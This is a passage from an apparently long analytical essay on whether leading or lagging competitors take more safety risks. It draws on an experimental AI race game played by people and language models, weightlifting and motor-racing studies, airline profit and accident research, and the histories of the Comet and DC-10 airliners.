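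The same problem affects the regression. People who like choosing Unsafe tend to end up in front and then keep choosing it, which can hide any tendency for a lead to make players choose Unsafe less often. That may be why the effect looks stronger once the analysis controls for the first move. A cleaner experiment would give randomly chosen players a head start.

The rules also limit how many precautions a lead allows. To get one step ahead, a player has to choose Unsafe in two more rounds than the rival. If the player then chooses Safe twice while the rival chooses Unsafe twice, the two are level and have made the same number of Unsafe moves. So the lead lets the player take only as many extra precautions as it skipped to get ahead. A firm that got ahead through better engineering could take more.

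### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues also ran the game with AI language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

In races with three to five players, they compared leaders and laggards for two small OpenAI models. Some of the prompts described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. These are GPT-5-nano's shares of Unsafe moves:

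| Description of the executive | In first place or tied for it | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Without a description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often when it was in front, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. With a risk-seeking description, it chose Unsafe most often when in front. Pham and colleagues suspect that Unsafe moves had put those players in front, as they do for people. The first result may also partly reflect which players count as leaders. Players tied for first do, so when everyone keeps choosing Safe, all the players are cautious leaders.

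The other model, GPT-5.4-nano, hardly responded to position. Without a description of the executive, it chose Unsafe 84% of the time when in front and 87% when in last place. The description had a much larger effect. In the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

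It is also unclear how well such models follow the race. Pham and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. These races are therefore better evidence about prompts than about how leaders and laggards behave.

### Weightlifters

Professional athletes compete for much more than £2. In weightlifting, each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts and must announce the weight before each attempt. The score is the sum of the athlete's best successful lift of each kind. Attempting a heavier weight raises the possible score, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point.

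Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. A lifter's rank often changes several times during a competition, partly through luck, so the researchers could compare the weights that the same lifter chose at different ranks in the same competition. This is close to the ideal test, which would follow one competitor as its position changes.

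Lifters took the least risk when they were in first place. The weight they attempted rose steadily as their rank fell from first to sixth, where they attempted about 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place. That is half the usual increase between attempts. (A simpler estimate, which does not fully correct for the effect of earlier lifts on rank, gives 0.9 kg.) Below sixth place, they chose lighter weights again, and from about eighteenth place down they chose much the same weights as leaders.

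This pattern fits the theory that laggards prefer risky strategies only while they have a realistic chance of catching up. The prizes also seem to matter. In the simpler estimates, the two largest jumps between neighbouring ranks were from first to second and from third to fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals.

Leaders nevertheless failed more often. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Athletes attempted an extra 1.8 kg in sixth place, which would reduce that advantage by only about two points. Tiredness explained little of the difference, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. Success rates were also lower at the Olympics and world championships than at the less prestigious European championships.

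Leaders chose the safest weights, but someone who saw only the failed lifts would conclude that they took the biggest risks. Accident figures for firms could be misleading in the same way if being in front puts staff under pressure, although a company's engineers have much longer to check their work than a weightlifter has.

The gaps between athletes mattered as well as their ranks. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those with a close rival above and a distant one below attempted 1.2 kg more, and those with a distant rival above and a close one below attempted 1.2 kg less, apparently to protect their place. But the evidence on pressure from below is mixed. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024), a study of bench-press competitions, found that lifters attempted heavier weights both when rivals threatened them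 from below and when they were chasing rivals above.

### Racing drivers

Drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car championship, seem to take more risks when lower-ranked drivers are close behind them in the standings. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, used results from NASCAR's top series, the Winston Cup, from 1990 to 2003 to model the chance that a driver would crash in a given race. They measured how many lower-ranked competitors were close enough to overtake each driver in the standings, and how much opportunity the driver had to move up.

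Drivers crashed more often when more rivals were close enough below them in the standings to threaten their position. This effect was larger than the effect of rivals within reach above them, and it was strongest when the standings changed little from race to race. Bothner and colleagues suggest that a settled ranking focuses drivers' attention on their nearest rivals.

Drivers with similar records may collide more because they spend more time near each other on the track, but that would not easily explain why rivals ranked below matter more than those ranked above. It is harder to tell whether threatened drivers choose to take more risks. They might instead make more mistakes under pressure, much as leading weightlifters fail at weights they could otherwise lift.

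*Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers* (Piezunka, Lee and colleagues, 2018) examines when competition turns into dangerous conflict. According to a summary by Greve, who writes about research on organisations, drivers of similar age collide especially often if they also have similar status, or if they are high in the rankings near the end of the season. On this evidence, the most dangerous competitors may be those at the top who are nearly level, as Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts.

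The NASCAR result seems to conflict with Genakos and Pagliero's finding that weightlifters became more cautious when the rival ranked below was close and the one above was far away. A likely explanation is that a weightlifter can defend a place with a modest lift that will probably succeed, whereas a driver cannot hold off a faster car by slowing down. A threatened leader's response may therefore depend on whether the safe choice also protects its position. A leading AI developer is in the driver's situation if testing a model takes months and a rival is weeks behind, but closer to the weightlifter's if customers would leave after one serious failure.

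### Private risk and risk to others

A player who suffered a setback in the AI race game lost only their own earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures also harm other people, and this difference matters for both leaders and laggards.

A player who is ahead is close to winning 100 units, and each further Unsafe move raises the chance of losing them to a setback. So even a solid finding that leaders protect their winnings would apply only to harms that a firm expects to pay for.

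The game also spares losing players any setback, even if they chose Unsafe in most rounds. When the maximum risk is 90%, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that a player facing an Unsafe rival does best to stay half a step behind and let the rival win and face the gamble. In a race that could end in a shared disaster, coming second would not protect the laggard, who might be the one to cause it. The game therefore leaves out the fear that holds back some laggards in Stafford and colleagues' model.

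The share of Unsafe moves is just as hard to apply to firms. The players' choices could not harm bystanders, and people willing to risk £2 of their own might refuse to risk a stranger's life. But a firm that passes most of the harm on to others has less reason to be careful than a player who stands to lose everything.

Weightlifting has the same limitation, since a failed lift mainly harms the athlete who attempted it. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2017), Genakos drew a parallel with a drug company that explores riskier projects when it is losing a patent race, but those projects also mostly risk the company's own money.

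Among these contests, motor racing is the most like a firm putting others at risk, because a crash can injure other drivers and wreck their cars. But the driver who causes the crash is usually in it too.

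## Airlines: established carriers, new entrants and profits

Airlines offer unusually good data on competition and safety. In the United States, even privately held airlines must disclose their financial results, and government investigators log every accident, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart striking a plane. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), chose to study airlines partly because of these data, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*.

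Airlines mostly buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so they barely compete on technology. One airline can still lead another in profits, size or experience, and the evidence is about those kinds of lead. Airlines also have more reason to be careful than firms whose accidents mostly harm strangers.

### Profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines had fewer accidents after profitable years, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An accident here means an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Each airline averaged 1.35 accidents a year but about one fatal accident every six years, so Rose mainly analyzed all accidents rather than just fatal ones.

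She measured profit by operating margin, which is profit from operations, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. She used the previous year's margin because a crash is expensive. If she had used the same year's margin, losses caused by a crash could have been mistaken for its cause.

Rose used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. It treats each flight as having a small chance of an accident, and lets that chance depend on the airline's circumstances:

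expected accidents = number of flights × exp(a + b × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of the airline's flights, the miles it has flown in the past, its share of international flights and whether it is based in Alaska. The model also controls for the year, because flying became much safer for everyone over those three decades.

Rose estimated b at −0.969, so each extra percentage point of margin was associated with about 1% fewer accidents. An increase of one standard deviation (7.6 points) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The standard error is 0.537, so if profits made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero about 7% of the time.

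The effect is modest. By comparison, Alaskan airlines, which flew in much harsher conditions, had about three and a half times the accident rate of similar airlines elsewhere.

### Does profit make an airline safer?

To check whether good management might explain both the profits and the safety, Rose added carrier fixed effects, which compare each airline only with its own long-run average. The estimated link between profits and accidents became stronger and more precise. The same airline tended to have more accidents after less profitable years, which permanent differences in management cannot explain. Fixed effects don't rule out causes that change over time, such as a new management team that improves both finances and safety.

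Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, raises another doubt about Rose's result. Three-quarters of her data come from before 1978, when the government deregulated the industry and let airlines compete freely on fares and routes. Savage suggests that the result may reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could replace old aircraft sooner with safer second-generation jets. If so, profits still improved safety, but this is weak evidence that rich firms make sacrifices for safety, because an airline gives up little by choosing a safer aircraft that is also the better product.

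Several well-known airlines were in severe financial trouble in the early 1980s, yet those years were among the safest on record. Savage thinks the industry may have been lucky. Another possibility is that a struggling airline still benefits for a while from the training, spare parts and well-maintained aircraft it paid for in better times, so accidents rise only years after it cuts spending.

Some direct evidence of cuts comes from a 1986 survey by the Air Line Pilots Association, a union. About half the pilots said their aircraft had too many components with overdue or postponed maintenance. One in ten said they often came under pressure to fly without required equipment, and another 40% said they sometimes did. Savage acknowledges that the union was not a neutral source. But Leon Moses and Savage found that pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say deregulation had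 harmed safety. Complaints about training and maintenance were also strongly linked to an airline's finances. Bias in the survey alone would not produce that difference between airlines, although staff at a failing company may complain more about everything.

Fuel prices provide a cleaner test, because airline managers don't control them. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, found that monthly accidents and serious incidents on US airlines from 1990 to 2014 were 8% to 9% higher three months after a 10% rise in fuel prices. Airlines also committed more workplace safety violations per inspection after fuel prices rose. These violations helped to predict accidents, while employee satisfaction did not, which suggests that the cause was managers' decisions rather than unhappy staff. However, the fuel result was statistically significant only at the three-month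 delay, and workplace violations are a rough measure of decisions about flight safety. Fuel prices also rise for every airline at once, so the study shows that financial pressure matters but not how leaders and laggards differ.

Stamolampros also examined market concentration, meaning how much a few airlines dominate the market. Accidents were somewhat less common when the market was more concentrated, as several of the race models would predict, but the result was not significant at the usual 5% level.

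### Small airlines and large ones

In Rose's data, the link between profits and accidents was strongest among small airlines, defined as those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year. For these airlines, a profit margin one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. She found no clear effect for the six largest airlines, which included American, Delta and United. However, the accident data are too noisy to show that the link really differed between small and large airlines.

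Rose therefore turned to incidents, which are hazardous events less serious than accidents and much more common. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest, higher profits went with more reported incidents. This time the difference between the groups was very unlikely to be due to chance. Airlines can leave incidents unreported, though, so the result for the largest could partly reflect more thorough reporting in good years. If struggling small airlines hid some of their incidents, the true effect of profits on them would be stronger than measured.

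Rose offers several reasons why profits might matter less to safety at a large airline than at a small one. A large airline can borrow or use its reserves in a bad year instead of cutting maintenance. Because it makes more flights, its accident record is a better measure of its true risk, so a decline in safety is harder to hide. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, may also watch it more closely.

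The finding therefore gives only limited support to the claim that leaders invest more in safety. Money seems to prevent accidents at firms that are short of it, but there is little evidence that extra profits make a rich firm even safer.

Experience is another kind of lead, and Rose measured it by the miles an airline had flown since 1954. It had little effect on the total number of accidents, but more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents and far fewer incidents. An additional 2.5 billion miles was associated with 63% fewer reported incidents.

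### Studies that disagree

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, repeated the analysis with post-deregulation data and found much the same pattern. According to Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, they found that higher profits were associated with fewer accidents across 12 major and 18 regional airlines between 1980 and 2002. When the two groups were analyzed separately, the link was significant at the 10% level for the regional airlines and not significant for the major airlines.

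Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, studied 120 Canadian airlines between 1976 and 1987. They too found no significant link at large airlines, but their result for small airlines was different. Small airlines with higher margins had more accidents, according to Savage. This may be because an airline can raise its margin by cutting maintenance. Small airlines that spent more on maintenance did have fewer accidents.

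Dionne and colleagues' results on debt are easier to reconcile with Rose's. Borrowing can make an airline safer by paying for newer equipment. It can also tempt owners to take more risks, because creditors and accident victims bear much of the loss if the airline fails. The study found that the equipment effect was larger at financially healthy airlines and the risk-taking effect was larger at troubled ones. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records, as the theory of limited liability predicts.

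Madsen thinks earlier researchers disagreed because they were looking for a linear relationship between profits and safety. He studied 133 US airlines, which had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007, and compared each airline's profits with its target. Accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its target. For every 10% that it finished above or below the target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%, according to BYU News. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

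Madsen's explanation is that people take risks, often without realising it, to meet a goal that is within reach. An airline that has comfortably beaten its target has no need to take risks, and one that is far below its target cannot close the gap by postponing some maintenance. The weightlifters in Genakos and Pagliero's study behaved similarly, taking the most risk when they had a realistic chance of catching up.

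If Madsen is right, a straight line fitted to profits and accidents could slope either way, depending on the sample. Accidents would seem to rise with profits among airlines that mostly missed their targets, because higher profits would bring them closer to the dangerous point, and to fall with profits among airlines that mostly beat their targets. This might explain the Canadian result, though nobody appears to have tested it on those data. Madsen's account fits less well with the finding that airlines with more debts than assets were less safe, since many of them were presumably far below any target.

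In Madsen's account, an airline's position relative to its competitors matters only indirectly, because its profit target depends on its own recent performance. The most profitable airline in the industry may therefore be just short of its target while a weaker one is well above its own. A lead would make a firm careful only if its managers were satisfied with it.

Other studies have not settled the question. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* finds some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but none in tests of those two variables alone. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, describe earlier findings on profits as mixed, but cite a 2020 study by Fardnia and colleagues that again found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines. Overall, the evidence suggests that financial trouble makes small airlines somewhat more dangerous, while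 any effect at large airlines is too small for these studies to detect.

### New entrants after 1978

Deregulation allowed new airlines into the market. The number of large jet airlines in the United States rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. The entrants were laggards in size, experience and usually finances. Many people worried about their safety, especially after an Air Florida jet crashed in Washington in 1982, partly because its pilots were inadequately qualified.

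The most alarming figure comes from *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), which found that between 1979 and 1986 the entrants' death risk per flight was twelve times that of the trunklines, the large airlines that had dominated the industry before deregulation. Death risk per flight is roughly the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it, so a crash that kills half the passengers counts as half a crash.

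*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) points out that only 3 of the 19 entrants had any passenger deaths, and each of those had just one fatal crash. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few crashes, its size is very uncertain. If the three crashes contributed equally, one fewer would have reduced the ratio from twelve to eight, and two fewer to four.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) compared the accidents, near-collisions in the air, FAA inspection results and maintenance spending of 25 entrants and 20 established airlines between 1982 and 1985. Theirs is one of the few studies to measure safety investment directly. They could not show that entrants were worse on any of these measures, and found weak evidence that entrants spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near-collisions. William Evans (1989) found that entrants had about half the accident rate of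 established airlines, other things being equal, perhaps because regulators examined new airlines more closely.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different kinds of accidents. Entrants did about as well as established airlines, or better, on total accidents, most of which kill nobody, but worse on fatal ones. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn (1989) found 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures among the newer jet airlines, compared with 0.22 among the established ones, and nearly four times the trunklines' rate of accidents due to pilot error. Entrants may have spent enough on safety but lacked experience, which would fit Rose's finding that experience reduces fatal accidents in particular, but there were too few fatal crashes for this to be more than a guess.

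The results also depend on which airlines count as entrants. Most researchers counted World Airways as one because it was new to scheduled flights, although it had flown charters for years. It had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, but so few flights that its accident rate was 51 per million departures. The next-highest rate among the large airlines in Rose's sample was 12.5. Kanafani and Keeler counted Southwest Airlines, which had previously flown only within Texas, as an entrant, but counted Pacific Southwest, which had flown only within California, as established.

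### The entrants of the 1990s and ValuJet

A second wave of new airlines arrived in the early 1990s, and Savage compared their safety records with those of established airlines. His averages don't adjust for differences in routes, weather or aircraft.

| Events per 100,000 departures, 1991–95 | New entrants | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents | 7.59 | 5.05 |
| Near-collisions in the air | 1.70 | 0.99 |
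| Pilots breaking flight rules | 1.48 | 2.46 |

Entrants had 50% more accidents and incidents than established carriers, but their pilots broke the rules less often. Near-collisions may depend more on how crowded the sky was than on the airline. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, similarly found in 1996 that jet airlines less than five years old had more incidents and faced more FAA enforcement action than older ones.

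One of these entrants was ValuJet. In May 1996, one of its DC-9s caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami. Savage recounts the stories that followed of poor maintenance and earlier problems in the air. ValuJet suspended operations, and senior FAA officials resigned or retired. The crash revealed weaknesses in the FAA's inspections. Until then, the agency had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and critics said this had brought it too close to the airlines. The crash happened after the period in Savage's table, so it did not produce the entrants' poor figures. ValuJet is an example of a dangerous entrant, but a single crash cannot show how safe entrants are in general.

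Savage's table lists Southwest and America West as established airlines, though both had been entrants in the previous decade. Most of the entrants that Barnett and Higgins studied had gone out of business by 1991. Entrants that survive eventually join the established group, which can make established airlines look safer than entrants even if no airline changes its behaviour.

More recent crashes are too rare to show whether low-cost airlines are safer than their older rivals. In 2017, more than four billion passengers boarded scheduled flights worldwide, and eight died in accidents, according to Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*. The death risk per boarding in 2008–2017 was less than half that of the previous decade. With so few deaths, one crash could decide the result, so any useful comparison would have to rely on incidents or inspections.

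### Why mainstream airlines are about equally safe

Airlines almost never advertise that they are safer than a competitor, and the accident records of similar airlines in the same region are usually statistically indistinguishable. Savage finds this puzzling, because economic theory predicts that airlines would differ in safety. If two airlines offer identical flights, they can compete only on price, and their profits disappear. If one is safer and charges more, they attract different passengers and both can make money.

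An airline has some reason to be safe even if passengers notice nothing. In Savage's model, S is the chance that a flight does not crash, e(S) is what the airline spends per flight on prevention, and D is what a crash would cost it, including the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost business. Its expected safety cost per flight is

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

Suppose spending another $1 per flight would cut the chance of a crash by one in ten million. The extra dollar pays for itself if a crash would cost the airline more than $10 million. The airline should keep adding precautions until the next one costs more than it saves. Spending more than that makes sense only if safety attracts passengers or allows higher fares.

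Passengers, however, can hardly tell which mainstream airlines are safer. Crashes are too rare to be a good measure of an airline's true risk, and they often have strange causes that may not be the airline's fault. Training and maintenance are mostly hidden, and even experts struggle to say how much a given measure reduces risk. Advertising a low crash rate might just remind people that planes crash. If passengers won't pay for extra safety because they can't see it, no airline gains by providing it. Airlines can more easily compete on schedules, seats and frequent-flier schemes.

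The same ignorance could lead every airline to cut safety to the minimum that pays for itself. Savage thinks this has not happened, partly because passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline and avoid it. Regulation also keeps airlines from offering very low levels of safety. A mainstream airline therefore has reason to keep its safety close to that of other mainstream airlines, whatever its market rank.

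Some airlines are nevertheless less safe than the rest, and Savage distinguishes those that do this deliberately from those that don't realise it. A firm close to bankruptcy can save money on maintenance, keep charging normal fares, and go out of business before the accidents happen. A less cynical manager may cut costs in the hope of surviving until business improves.

Other airlines misjudge the risk. Savage borrows the psychologist James Reason's model, in which safety defences are like slices of Swiss cheese, each with some holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. An airline can remove a defence and fly for years without trouble, so a maintenance manager will struggle to prove that a proposed cut is dangerous. New entrants are especially likely to misjudge the risk because they lack experience. This helps to explain how a laggard could be less safe without wanting to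 take more risks.

### What a crash costs the airline

Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) measured how much business US airlines lost after fatal crashes. They found that crashes before deregulation had virtually no effect on demand. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airline lost a total of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. Rose notes that this estimate is only marginally significant. The airline's shares fell by about 1.5% on average in the first two trading days after a crash with passengers on board, a loss of roughly $12 million in 1990 dollars.

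Those penalties look small next to the harm, but they are hard to interpret. Passengers may already expect every airline to have an occasional crash, so one crash gives them little reason to change their view of an airline's safety. They might still abandon an airline that had become careless, and fear of this might keep airlines careful. Or passengers may pay little attention to safety records, in which case reputation protects them very little. Rose concludes that studies of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

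An airline may also lose business when a competitor crashes. Savage reports that in Taiwan, an airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average, while demand for other airlines temporarily fell by 5%. When passengers blame the whole industry, a leader has a reason to care about the laggards' safety as well as its own.

### Where the rules make a difference

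Airline safety differs much more between countries than between similar airlines. Between 2000 and 2007, the death risk per flight was about 1 in 14 million for airlines from traditional rich countries, 1 in 2 million for those from newly rich or industrialising countries, and 1 in 800,000 for those from other developing countries. Arnold Barnett found no significant differences within each group. Khadivar and colleagues studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found that airlines based in countries with stricter laws, stronger enforcement and better airports had better safety records, after allowing for the airlines' finances. This supports the idea that minimum safety standards matter more than an airline's competitive position, but rich countries also have better hospitals, roads and workplaces, so aviation rules may not explain the whole difference.

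Changes in US safety rules and enforcement have had ambiguous results. In 1978, the FAA tightened the requirements for pilots, maintenance and equipment on commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes. According to Rose, commuter airlines' deaths per million boardings were less than half as high in 1979–85 as in 1970–78. Savage attributes most of this improvement to airlines replacing piston-engined aircraft with larger turboprops as traffic grew. Meanwhile, enforcement weakened as the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from about 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, but the overall accident figures for those years show no sign of harm.

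A large airline can also set the standard for smaller ones. In the 1970s, when US commuter airlines had far more accidents than jet airlines, those that flew as part of the Allegheny commuter network had a safety record about as good as the jets'. Rose doubts that routes and equipment fully explain this record, and takes it as a sign that the airlines' own safety investment made a difference. Allegheny was a jet airline, and may have insisted on higher standards because a crash in its network would have damaged its reputation.

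## Aircraft manufacturers: the Comet, the DC-10 and the 737 MAX

Airlines barely compete on technology, but the companies that build their aircraft do. Developing an airliner takes years and billions of dollars, and an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one maker's aircraft tends to buy more of them, so a lead of a few months can bring in orders for decades. There have been too few of these races to analyze statistically. But after a bad crash, investigators often publish what the engineers knew, what they tested and who warned them, which shows safety investment much more directly than an accident rate does.

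The histories of the Comet, the DC-10 and the 737 MAX show how three companies used the time they had. These aircraft are famous because they crashed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often leaders build dangerous aircraft.

### The Comet: a long lead and a misleading test

In 1946 the British company de Havilland began to design a jet airliner rather than another conventional propeller airliner. The state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), ordered the Comet in January 1947, before a prototype existed. The prototype flew in July 1949, and on 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Boeing's first jet transport prototype did not fly until July 1954, so de Havilland had a technological lead of about five years over Boeing, which eventually beat it.

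To make money, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to hold a pressure about 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than the air outside. Engineers call this working pressure difference P, and the Comet's was about 50% greater than usual. Every flight pressurizes and depressurizes the cabin, and after enough cycles, metal fatigue can make a crack start and spread under a load that the metal could easily bear once.

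British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its normal operating pressure (P) without permanent damage, and to be designed so that its material would not reach breaking point below 2P. De Havilland designed for 2.5P and tested to 2P. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the court of inquiry into the crashes, the company and the regulator both believed that a cabin which survived 2P would not fail from fatigue at P.

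By 1953, regulators had begun to doubt this and proposed tests with thousands of pressure cycles. De Havilland took a section of cabin from the earlier tests and applied the working pressure about 16,000 times. The section eventually cracked at the corner of a window, but the company expected an aircraft to make only about 10,000 flights in its life, so it found the result reassuring.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles | Result |
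|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000, including earlier tests | Cracked in September 1953 |
| Aircraft that broke up near Elba | 1,290 | 35 people died in January 1954 |
| Aircraft that broke up near Naples | 900 | 21 people died in April 1954 |
| Aircraft tested in a water tank afterwards | 3,060 | Burst in June 1954 |

The company's own caution made the test misleading. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the earlier overload to 2P had made the metal at the window corners, where stress was concentrated, more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not undergone this overload. De Havilland had also calculated only the average stress near the corners, about 28,000 psi. Later measurements suggested more than 40,000 psi at the edge, in an alloy that breaks at about 65,000 psi.

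### Did de Havilland skip a known precaution?

The court decided that de Havilland was not to blame. The company had followed what engineers then considered good practice, and in several respects had done more than the rules required.

Some evidence points the other way. Engineers had known about metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, as Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out, although they lacked good ways to test for it. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. Shute had worked for de Havilland as an engineer.

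More seriously, the company's chief structural engineer told the court that he had known the earlier overload might lengthen the test section's life, but had thought the margin was large enough that this would not matter. The regulator's draft rule of June 1953 also called for cycles above the working pressure, to allow for differences between aircraft built to the same design. De Havilland's test used only the working pressure.

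The court's expert advisers expected the lifetimes of supposedly identical structures to vary by at least nine to one when stresses were high. If the test section was one of the strongest, a weak one might have lasted only about 2,000 cycles, even without the effect of the overload. So when the Comet entered service in 1952, de Havilland faced a hazard that almost nobody understood. By late 1953 it had reasons to test a fresh cabin, but it misjudged how strong those reasons were.

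The decision to resume flights after the Elba crash is harder to defend. BOAC stopped its passenger services at once, and a committee from the airline, de Havilland and the regulator listed everything that might have gone wrong. They modified the aircraft to address each possibility they took seriously, and thought fire was the most likely cause. Nobody on the committee proposed strengthening the cabin against fatigue, partly because of the 1953 test. The Air Safety Board, which advised the government, acknowledged that no one had found a satisfactory explanation but recommended resuming normal service. Comets carried passengers again from 23 March 1954, and 16 days later another crashed into the sea near Naples.

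On 18 April, government scientists decided to put a whole Comet in a water tank and pressurise it repeatedly. The cabin burst in late June, about ten weeks later, which was roughly as long as the Comets had been out of service after Elba. Had the scientists started in January, they might have found the fault before the Naples flight, though they would have had less reason to suspect the cabin and very little wreckage to examine.

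De Havilland and BOAC could have kept the Comet grounded for longer without losing the race, and did not. Boeing's prototype had yet to fly, and its airliner was more than four years from carrying passengers. But an idle fleet costs its owner money every day, however far behind its rivals are.

### What Boeing and Douglas learned

The Comet investigation was unusually open. De Havilland published the design lessons in its company magazine and discussed them with foreign organisations, according to Aerossurance. In February 1955 the aviation minister told Parliament that the government accepted all the court's recommendations and that new pressurised aircraft would generally have to go through tank tests (Hansard, 1955). A 1956 British rule required manufacturers to run repeated-pressure tests on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

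De Havilland had designed the Comet to be "safe-life", which means engineers estimate how long each critical part will last and replace or repair it before then. Boeing designed the competing 707 to be "fail-safe", which means that if one part cracks, others carry the load, and the structure stops or diverts the crack before it spreads too far. This can make an aircraft heavier or more complicated, but it protects passengers even if engineers overestimate the life of a part.

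Boeing probably adopted this approach before the Comet investigation could influence it. Its prototype first flew on 15 July 1954, only about three weeks after the tank test, so the company must have designed most of the structure before anyone knew why the Comets had crashed. Boeing could still use the findings in the four years before the 707 entered service. Douglas had the court's report before it publicly committed itself to building the DC-8 in June 1955.

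De Havilland's redesigned Comet 4 began the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, but Boeing's 707 followed 22 days later. De Havilland and its successor built 114 Comets of all types, including prototypes, while Douglas built 556 DC-8s. The followers had bigger aircraft as well as better information, so the crashes were not the only reason the Comet lost. Still, the crashes killed passengers and damaged de Havilland's reputation, and Boeing and Douglas learned from them without bearing those losses.

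The followers' knowledge was also incomplete. In 1977 a Boeing 707 crashed at Lusaka in Zambia after fatigue cracks led to the failure of its horizontal tail. The 707 had been in service for decades, long enough to reveal a hazard that the short-lived Comet 1 could not have. Chisholm, Rufin and colleagues (2016), in *Forty Years of Structural Durability and Damage Tolerance at Boeing Commercial Airplanes*, explain that fail-safe design gave mechanics no guidance on where or how often to look for cracks. Regulators changed the rules in 1978, and Boeing began to calculate how quickly cracks would grow so that inspectors could find them in time.

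### The DC-10: a short lead and repeated warnings

In the late 1960s, several American airlines wanted a wide-bodied jet smaller than Boeing's 747. McDonnell Douglas offered the DC-10 and Lockheed offered the L-1011 TriStar. Both had three engines, and they were so similar that they competed for almost exactly the same customers. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, more than eight months before the L-1011. Part of that lead was luck, because Rolls-Royce, which made the L-1011's engines, had gone bankrupt in February 1971.

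Many aircraft doors close from the inside, like a bath plug, so cabin pressure pushes them more firmly into the frame. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, which left more room for cargo, but latches had to hold it shut against the pressure.

An electric motor closed the latches. A baggage handler then pulled down a handle on the outside, which moved locking pins into place and closed a small vent. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to jam, leaving the handle up and the vent open as a warning. But the linkage was so flexible that, with enough force, the handler could pull the handle down and close the vent even though the latches were not secure.

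As the aircraft climbed, the growing pressure could then burst the door open. The cargo hold would lose its air at once, while the passenger cabin above was still pressurized. The difference in pressure would push the cabin floor down into the hold, and the cables that controlled the tail ran through that floor.

McDonnell Douglas had several warnings. In 1969 its subcontractor Convair, which built the fuselage and doors, drafted an analysis describing how a door failure could cause the loss of an aircraft. In 1970 a cargo door blew open during a pressure test on the ground, and part of the floor collapsed.

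On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the floor gave way. The damage left the captain, Bryce McCormick, with only limited control of the tail, but he landed the aircraft in Detroit, using the engines to help steer. All 67 people on board survived.

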